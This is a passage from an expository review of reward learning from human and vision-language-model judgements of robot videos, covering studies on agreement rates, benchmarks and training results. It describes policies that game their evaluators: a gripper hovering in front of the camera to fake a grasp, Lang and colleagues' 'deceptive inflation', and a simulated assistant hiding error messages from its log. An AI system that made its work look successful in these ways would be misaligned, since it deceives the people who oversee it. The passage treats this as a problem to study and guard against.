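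This risk is probably greater with short clips, because viewers give hundreds of answers while the policy trains, and the policy has many chances to find and refine a trick. In ICPL, the language model writes the reward from variables in the simulator, such as the distance between the gripper and the object, and is unlikely to write a term that rewards blocking the camera. But a policy might look successful by accident, and the viewer would then select the reward program that produced it. If that happened in the final choice, there would be no later round to correct it.

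### Why unlimited answers would not help

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse mathematically what happens when viewers see only part of what an agent does. They assume that a viewer forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. The standard method treats these judgements as if they reflected the behaviour's true value, so it learns the apparent value instead.

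The gripper makes a simple example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. A grasp and a gripper hovering in front of the object look identical, and the viewer believes that 90% of such pictures show a grasp:

| What happens | What the viewer sees | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot grasps the object | Gripper over object | 10 | 9 |
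| The robot hovers in front of it | Gripper over object | 0 | 9 |
| The robot drops the object | Object falls | 0 | 0 |

A policy that tries to grasp the object and succeeds 60% of the time has a true value of 6 and an apparent value of 5.4. A policy that always hovers has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 9, so training selects hovering. Collecting more answers would only make the estimates of 5.4 and 9 more precise. A more sceptical viewer, who believes that only half of these pictures show a grasp, would lower the apparent values to 3 and 5, but hovering would still have the higher one.

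Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a policy can look better while lowering its true value. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better because it makes the viewer overestimate its behaviour more, as the hovering gripper does. In *overjustification*, the policy makes the viewer underestimate its behaviour less, but becomes worse by doing so.

As an example of overjustification, suppose a robot can grasp the object every time. Its behaviour has a true value of 10, but the viewer has some doubt and rates it 9. If the robot turns the object towards the camera to prove that it is holding it, the lost time reduces the true value to 9.5, and the viewer also rates it 9.5. Training favours this policy because its rating is higher, although the plain grasp would have served the viewer better.

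The researchers prove that at least one of these problems must occur when the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best. Their theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same picture. The proof depends on a simple relationship between averages:

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. The viewer must therefore overestimate its behaviour more, underestimate it less, or both. The theorem does not depend on the recording's length, so it applies to both clips and policy videos.

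Software could take the viewer's uncertainty into account, but this is not always enough to determine the correct values. In the gripper example, the answers establish only that 0.9 times the value of a grasp plus 0.1 times the value of hovering equals 9, compared with 0 for a drop. This is true if a grasp is worth 10 and hovering is worth 0, but also if a grasp is worth 0 and hovering is worth 90. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty *ambiguity*, and show that it can persist even with unlimited answers and exact knowledge of the viewer's beliefs. OpenAI's white lines address it by making grasping and hovering look different.

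The researchers also tested their ideas in small simulations of a software assistant that installs programs while the viewer sees only a log. In one, the assistant could hide error messages. The standard method missed the best policy in all four settings. A method given the viewer's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these to luck. The simulated viewers followed the theory's assumptions exactly, and a designer would not know real people's beliefs so precisely.

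One suggestion is to combine many answers that are easy to collect but based on partial information with a few that are harder to collect but based on complete information. For a gripper, this could mean checking some apparent grasps with touch sensors.

### Showing behaviour before it happens

Viewers can also misjudge a policy because nobody has recorded it in the situations that matter. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, address this with a method called ReQueST, which creates recordings of behaviour that has not happened. Software first learns from existing recordings how the environment responds to actions. It then generates four kinds of behaviour for a person to label:

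- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal a trick before a policy learns it
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which may show dangers
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far

The person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the software retrains the reward models. In a navigation test, the agent trained near its goal and far from a trap, but later started next to the trap. Methods that used only real recordings from training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap.

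A program supplied the labels in these tests, so the tests don't show whether people could judge the generated behaviour. Reddy and colleagues warn that unrealistic examples can be hard to interpret. Their software can make examples more informative by making them less realistic, and the best balance depended on the task. In the navigation test, it had to generate positions the agent could not have reached in training, while in a car-racing game, realistic sequences worked best.

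Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with people. An agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring safely, and a neural network learned to generate video from recordings of their exploration. Drawing reward curves over the generated videos took another 10 hours. The 700 videos included 200 that the software generated specifically to have a very high or very low predicted reward.

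In the arena with the open edge, training on human feedback led to between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning with a programmed reward, and those that remained were mainly the contractors' own falls. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. When the researchers removed every recording that contained an unsafe event and repeated the whole process, the final agent was about as safe, so people could teach it to avoid the edge without any recording of a fall.

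However, human feedback defined only part of the task. Contractors gave the agent higher rewards the closer it was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues added a programmed bonus for eating apples to prevent this. They also stress that people need high-quality generated video to give meaningful feedback. A generator that gets the physics wrong could mislead viewers in a new way, by showing an outcome that would never occur.

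Generated clips also don't solve the gripper problem, because a generated video of a hovering gripper would look as convincing as a real one from the same angle. They are most useful for training a reward model, which needs examples of situations the policy has not reached. For policy videos, a designer with a simulator can more easily start each trained policy in a few difficult positions, such as next to the edge, and record what it does.

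## Vision-language models as viewers of the same videos

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. Software can send it the same videos and questions that people get. If its answers are close enough to theirs, people no longer have to watch every video.

Researchers use vision-language models in two ways. In the first, the model compares two recordings, and its choices train a reward model as human choices do in the pairwise loop. RL-VLM-F (2024) is an early example, but according to *Robometer* (2026), it compares only the final frame of each recording. A final frame can show that a package reached its goal, but not whether the robot pushed it there or threw it. *Robometer*'s reward model compares full videos.

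In the second, the model watches a trained policy and diagnoses faults in the reward code. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RDA, that splits an instruction into subtasks and writes reward code with a term for each. After training, GPT-5 receives frames from the rollouts and the values of the reward terms. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, explains the score, and revises the reward code used to train the best policy.

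In one test, a simulated humanoid had to stand behind a package and push it with both hands, but it leaned its torso against the package instead. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact. The new code multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward. In ICPL, the viewer picks videos without giving such reasons, so the language model has to infer them.

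Adding the rollout analysis raised the average success rate from 55% to 83% across this task and one where an arm plugs in a charger. The video may not account for all of this gain, because GPT-5 also saw the reward values. GPT-4.1 rated the policies as following their instructions much more closely too, but this doesn't show whether people would agree.

### How often models and people choose the same video

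The most direct test is the Gran Turismo study, in which Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare videos of racing agents. Each person judged 20 to 30 pairs from a pool of 100, and at least two people judged each pair. GPT-4.1 compared agents from the same pool using video, driving data or both.

| Judge | Information | Agreement with people | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
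| Another person | Video | 78.5% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | Video and driving data | 74.1% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | Driving data | 71.5% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | Video | 63.0% | 67% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes each pair has a right answer and that all judges make mistakes independently. Two people who agree on 78.5% of pairs are then each right about 88% of the time. If a person is right with probability p and a model with probability q, they agree with probability

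$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

Ma and colleagues call the 78.5% an upper bound for the model, but by this formula a model that was always right would agree with people 88% of the time.

With video alone, GPT-4.1 was much less accurate than people, who also had only the video. Giving it the driving data closed most of the gap. Adding video to the data raised agreement by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance with only 200 to 300 human answers. A model that needs such data can't simply replace human viewers where the data doesn't exist.

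Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, report higher agreement. They tested eight fairly small models, which first described each video's smoothness, progress and contact with objects, then compared the descriptions. Three people judged 200 pairs of videos, and the models agreed with their majority vote on 78% to 87% of pairs from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and on 88.5% to 93% of pairs from simulated copies of seven real tabletop tasks.

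The tabletop comparisons were probably easier, because three of the six policies succeeded in more than half of their real trials and the other three in fewer than 8%. Nine of the 15 possible pairings matched a competent policy with one that almost always failed. A majority vote also removes some human mistakes. If three people are each right 88% of the time, their majority is right 96% of the time. These agreement rates therefore aren't directly comparable with those from Gran Turismo.

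Some of the remaining disagreement came from the order of the videos. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two videos, the models kept the same preference in 91.5% of cases. In the other 8.5%, the answer in one of the two orders must contradict the human's. With random ordering, these reversals account for about 4 percentage points of disagreement. That is nearly half of the total on the tabletop tasks, if the reversal rate was the same for the 200 pairs. Software could query the models in both orders and treat conflicting answers as a tie.

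### Benchmarks that score single videos

For training, a model often has to score one video instead of comparing two. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Each model rated how well the robot in a video had carried out an instruction, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. The table shows the average distance from the correct score for five of the models. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

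| Model | Average error, all groups of episodes | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The RoboArena column is the better comparison with human judgement because it covers 1,000 attempts by real policies, which human evaluators had scored for progress. Most other episodes started as successful demonstrations. Software turned some of them into failures by cutting the video short or changing the instruction, and a person checked whether the resulting score was justified. The researchers discarded examples that failed this check, which probably removed many ambiguous videos and made the benchmark easier than ordinary use.

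RoboReward 8B had an advantage over the general-purpose models because it was trained on about 45,000 examples from the same sources, scored on the same scale. Its results still suggest that a small specialised model can do this job as well as a much larger one. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A model's error can vary greatly between robots, which its average doesn't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of recordings and 1.37 on another. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models on one group, at 0.40, but 1.49 on a different one. A good overall result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will judge a robot that the benchmark doesn't include.

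*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models of this kind can give contradictory rewards to the same recording when the instruction is paraphrased. A designer can easily check for this by rewording the instruction several times and comparing the scores.

### Movements that only look right

The ROOT experiments compared model ratings with physical measurements. Sadikoglu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to watch policies during the search and a panel of three other models to rate the final ones. For each policy, the panel received the task description, videos from three angles and facts from the simulator, such as whether the robot had fallen. Two of the tasks were a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, and a pace, in which legs on the same side move together. The table includes two competing methods, Language2Reward and LAPP.

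| Gait | Method | Panel's rating out of 5 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot | Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Trot | LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Pace | ROOT | 4.50 | 78.4% |
| Pace | Language2Reward | 4.39 | 13.7% |
| Pace | LAPP | 4.17 | 7.5% |

The panel gave nearly the same rating to trots that scored 86.8% and 9.8% on the measurement. That measurement multiplies four scores, for survival, speed, foot contact and smoothness, so a robot with perfect coordination at the wrong speed would also score badly. The similar ratings therefore don't prove that the panel misread the leg movements. But Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that model ratings alone can't establish correct coordination.

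ROOT's prompts also warn the models about specific mistakes. The final judges must assess travel relative to the floor, because the camera follows the robot, so a moving robot can stay in the middle of the picture. If the video seems to show a fall, the simulator's record determines whether the robot fell. During the search, measurements override the video description when the two conflict. These safeguards help only in a simulator or on a robot with suitable sensors.

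Imperfect video feedback can still improve a search. In a version of ROOT without records of earlier experiments, also removing the video feedback reduced measured accuracy on a canter from 19.6% to 1.4%. The full system reached 70.5%, but Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test it without video feedback, so the feedback's contribution to that result is unknown.

### Training a real robot on a model's scores

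An agreement rate doesn't show how much harm the remaining errors do. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore trained a physical robot arm with rewards from a person and from two models. The person said whether each attempt had succeeded, while the models scored it from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested each policy in 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
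|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Human rewards produced the best results, but their lead over RoboReward 8B is uncertain. If the two policies for the monkey task were equally good, a gap of at least five successes in 20 trials would appear by chance about one time in five. Rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 produced clearly worse results than human rewards on both tasks, although the model's average error on the benchmark was less than one point on the five-point scale.

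A model's success labels are less reliable when success is rare. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, and the policy succeeds 5% of the time, as it did on the monkey task before training. The model labels 14% of attempts as successes, and about two-thirds of those labels are false. Once the policy succeeds 75% of the time, only about 4% of the success labels are false. A person could therefore judge the early attempts and the model could judge the later ones, although the researchers did not test this.

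### What a model viewer saves

A vision-language model is most useful when there are many videos to compare. Wang and colleagues used up to 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies, or 30,000 for all 15 pairs. One person would need 57 hours to make that many comparisons at the rate White and colleagues measured for short clips, which was 8.7 a minute.

The saving is much smaller when training takes up most of the time. The Gran Turismo system trains five agents per round, so GPT-4.1 has only ten pairs to compare. Fully training a racing agent takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, and each round used a fifth of that training, or roughly two days per agent. Replacing the human viewer saves perhaps a few minutes of watching per round, plus any delay before a person is available.

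Stored model answers might also reduce the training needed. Ma and colleagues tested whether earlier preferences could identify bad reward programs before any agent trained on them. The software applied each new program to old recordings and checked how often its rewards agreed with those preferences. The agreement rate predicted later comparisons clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences, but each search collected at most 40.

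Automatic viewing saves people much more work when new behaviour can be produced quickly. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a planner that needs no training to control a simulated human body with 700 muscles. This reduced the time to test a reward program from hours or days to minutes, so a person viewing the videos would have to be available almost constantly. The resulting reward programs made the body walk further than Eureka's did, but slightly less far than a reward designed by people.

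Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each new video with the best one so far, and the software repeated the assessments because the answers were inconsistent. Soedarmadji and colleagues argue that a wrong assessment does little lasting harm, since the resulting reward usually fails to improve the movement and the system rejects it. But the same model decides whether the movement improved. Repeating its assessments can cancel out random mistakes, but not a consistent preference for the wrong movement.

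### What people still need to watch

There is a reasonable case for having people only set the goal and check samples of the models' judgments. People disagree with each other, and GPT-4.1 with driving data came close to their level of agreement. In Wang and colleagues' tabletop tests, two of the eight models ranked all six policies in the same order as their real success rates, and the other six typically reversed only one neighbouring pair. A person could check 200 random pairs of short clips in about 23 minutes. If a model's true agreement rate is 90%, that check will usually measure it to within about 4 percentage points.

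A random sample can miss errors concentrated in one place. If a benchmark had equal numbers of videos from 14 robots, a model could be wrong about every video of one robot and still score 93%. Training also favours behaviour that the model overrates. People should therefore check some videos of every robot and task, and the highest-rated videos in particular, since a policy that has learned to look right without doing the task would appear there.

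The strongest evidence on safety comes from the Gran Turismo searches. Far more of the final agents stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track when the comments came from humans than when they came from a language model. In both groups, GPT-4.1 chose which agent to keep, so automatic selection worked well as long as a person commented on the selected agent. That person had to watch one agent per round instead of five.

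It is harder to hand over judgements of new behaviour and matters of taste to a vision-language model, because there may be nothing to check its judgements against. Ma and colleagues also trained one agent to race in reverse and another to drift as much as possible. Neither task had a score, so people watched the results to decide whether the agents did what was asked.
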